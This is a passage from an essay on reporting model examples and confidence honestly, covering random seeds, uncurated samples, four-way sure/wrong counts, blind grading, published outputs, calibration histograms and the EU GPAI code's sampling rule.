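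Readers also need the size of the pool and enough information to repeat the draw. A computer's random draw starts from a number called a seed, and anyone with the same pool, program and seed will get the same examples. An author can still try a hundred seeds and keep the best, so readers might wonder why a draw used a seed like 48,213. Using consecutive seeds from zero leaves little room for choice. *Enhancing Creative Generation on Stable Diffusion-based Models* (2025) does this in its appendix, which shows images made with seeds 0 to 11 for two image generators and 0 to 17 for two others.

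Papers on image generators often call pictures "uncurated" if nobody picked them for their quality. Even uncurated pictures can come from a restricted pool. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, show an uncurated set of generated faces. For this figure, they used a "truncation trick" that avoids the most extreme random inputs, from which a generator is more likely to produce strange pictures. They disclosed the trick but didn't use it when they calculated their quality scores, so the faces in the figure come from a narrower pool than the pictures they scored.

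An author might draw examples of a model's confidence at random, but only from clean photographs or from questions that the model didn't decline. Readers need to know about any such filter to judge the sample.

If other people can run the model, they can check the examples themselves. *GANspection* (2019) ran a published image generator trained on photographs of celebrities and found many visible flaws in its faces. The faces in the original paper looked much better, so *GANspection* concluded that the paper's samples were probably "highly selective and cherry picked". The gap in quality doesn't prove selection, because small differences in how a generator is trained or run can also affect the pictures. Readers would not have had to guess if the original paper had stated its selection rule.

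### Showing all four combinations

Readers need to know how many answers were sure and right, sure and wrong, unsure and right, and unsure and wrong. In the banded example, if "sure" means the high band, the estimated counts for the whole pool are as follows.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 5,640 | 360 |
| Unsure | 2,560 | 1,440 |

A typical showcase would leave out the groups of 360 and 2,560, which together make up 29% of the pool. A better figure would include a few random examples from each of the four groups, along with the counts. Readers need the counts because the examples are partly selected on correctness. Without the counts, an equal number of examples from each group would suggest that half of the sure answers are wrong, when the real share is about 6%.

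An author should also show the model's most confident errors, since these can do the most harm to someone who relies on the model's confidence. The author should report how many answers the model gave with similar confidence, so that readers can judge whether there are too many errors. For example, a calibrated model that gives 1,000 answers with 99% confidence will get about ten wrong, and a list of those ten will look alarming without the total.

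### Grading without seeing the confidence

Many answers are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and a judge who sees that the model was 99% sure may be more likely to accept a doubtful one. This could make useless confidence look informative. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are clearly right, 15% are clearly wrong and 10% are borderline, and half of the borderline answers should be accepted. If the model assigns its confidence at random, its true accuracy is 80% at every confidence level. But if the judge accepts every borderline answer given with high confidence and rejects every one given with low confidence, measured accuracy will be 85% for high-confidence answers and 75% for low-confidence ones.

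To prevent this, the author can hide the model's confidence from the graders, shuffle the answers from different bands together and have at least two people grade them. With chatbots, the author should also remove phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" from the answers before grading. The same precautions make sense when another language model does the grading. Its grades should also be checked against human grades, a step missing from most of the papers reviewed by Ilia and Aziz.

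### Publishing every output

The most complete solution is to publish all the model's answers with their confidence and grades. Readers can then draw their own examples, try other boundaries for the bands and calculate any statistic the paper omits. For results on many data sets, Dau and colleagues similarly suggest putting detailed spreadsheets online if they don't fit in the paper.

Hospitals often can't publish their scans, and developers may keep test questions secret so that future models don't train on them. They could still publish the confidence and grade for each answer, which are all that readers need to calculate calibration and AUROC. A table with those two columns and 10,000 rows is a small file and reveals little about patients or questions. Where privacy allows, a third column for the type of case would also let readers check whether calibration is poor for some types.

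*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues, 2025) begins with reliability diagrams for one brain-tumour patient, before and after a change to the network's training. The change greatly reduced the network's overconfidence for this patient, but readers can't tell from one patient whether it did so in general. For image segmentation, a single plot can instead show how calibration varies from patient to patient.

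Barfoot and colleagues therefore also make a reliability diagram for every image and combine them in what they call a dataset reliability histogram. The horizontal axis shows bins of predicted probability, as in an ordinary diagram. For each bin, the plot shows how many images had each observed frequency, instead of one average over all images.

Such a plot would have revealed the cancelling errors in the earlier example of two patients. It would have shown one mark 15 points above the diagonal and another 15 points below it, rather than a single mark on the diagonal.

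The method works because the model makes a very large number of predictions per scan, one for each point in the image. If a model gives only one answer per image, a single image doesn't provide enough predictions for a reliability diagram, but the images from one hospital or of one type of case still could.

### Current rules on examples and uncertainty

Some official guidance already requires random examples. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) has a chapter on safety and security, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies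 that provide the most advanced models.

Companies must also include any outputs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, even if they aren't in the random sample, and supply a sufficiently large number of further random samples if the AI Office asks. This combination is sensible because the random samples show what ordinary outputs look like, the chosen ones draw attention to important failures, and the full results show how common those failures are.

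Five samples are far too few to replace the results. If a model misbehaves in 10% of its outputs, five random samples will contain no misbehaviour 59% of the time. Even if all five are fine, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. The code's stated purpose for the samples is to help outsiders interpret the results.

The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. The sampling rule concerns evaluations of serious risks and doesn't specifically require evidence about a model's confidence. The reports go to the AI Office, so the public may not see the samples.

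*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German guide for developers and auditors, treats uncertainty as a separate risk area with its own objectives, criteria and measures. The guide's other areas include reliability in standard cases, robustness and the interception of errors. An auditor who follows it therefore can't treat good accuracy as proof that the uncertainty estimates are good too. For medical image segmentation, Ziaee and Ovens go further and name the kinds of measure every study should report at a minimum, but their recommendation doesn't cover how to choose the images a study shows.

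### Costs and loopholes

Grading is often most of the work. If an expert needs ten minutes per answer, grading the banded sample of 150 takes 25 hours, and grading the whole pool of 10,000 takes almost 1,700. To reduce the standard error in the high band from 3.4 points to 1 point, the expert would have to grade about 560 answers from that band, which would take more than 90 hours. Authors with small budgets may have to accept wide margins of error, but they can still report them.

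People can look through images much faster. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) presents a tool that groups similar pictures. In one case study, an analyst used it to divide 60,000 generated faces and about 67,500 real ones into 250 groups. She quickly scanned ten groups, which held about 4,200 generated images and 2,700 real ones, and noticed that the generator produced poor face paint, which was rare in its training data. This is a good way to discover a failure, but the ten groups may not be a random sample, so someone would still have to count how often the failure occurs.

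Lack of space is a weaker excuse, because the selection rule, pool size, seed and four counts fit in a caption, and the remaining examples can go online.

A more serious objection is that random examples may leave out the unsure answers that a figure is meant to show. In the banded example, where the model is right 82% of the time, six random answers have a 30% chance of including no errors and a 53% chance of including nothing from the low band. Drawing two answers from each band solves most of this problem. An author can also hand-pick one clear example to explain how the method works, as long as the author labels it as hand-picked in the caption and the evidence comes from elsewhere.

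Even the strictest rule for choosing examples from a pool does not stop an author from choosing a favorable pool. Someone could try a model on ten test sets and draw random examples from the one where its confidence looked best. Fixing the seed and publishing every output for that test set would not reveal the other nine. Dau and colleagues tried to prevent this with a pledge to test on a whole archive, but some researchers ignored it.

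It is safer if the author has no control over the cases. A hospital considering a diagnostic model could collect its own recent scans, choose the bands and the seed, and ask the developer to run the finished model on them. The developer could still decline to take part or ask to keep an unfavourable result private, so the two should agree beforehand that the hospital may publish whatever it finds.
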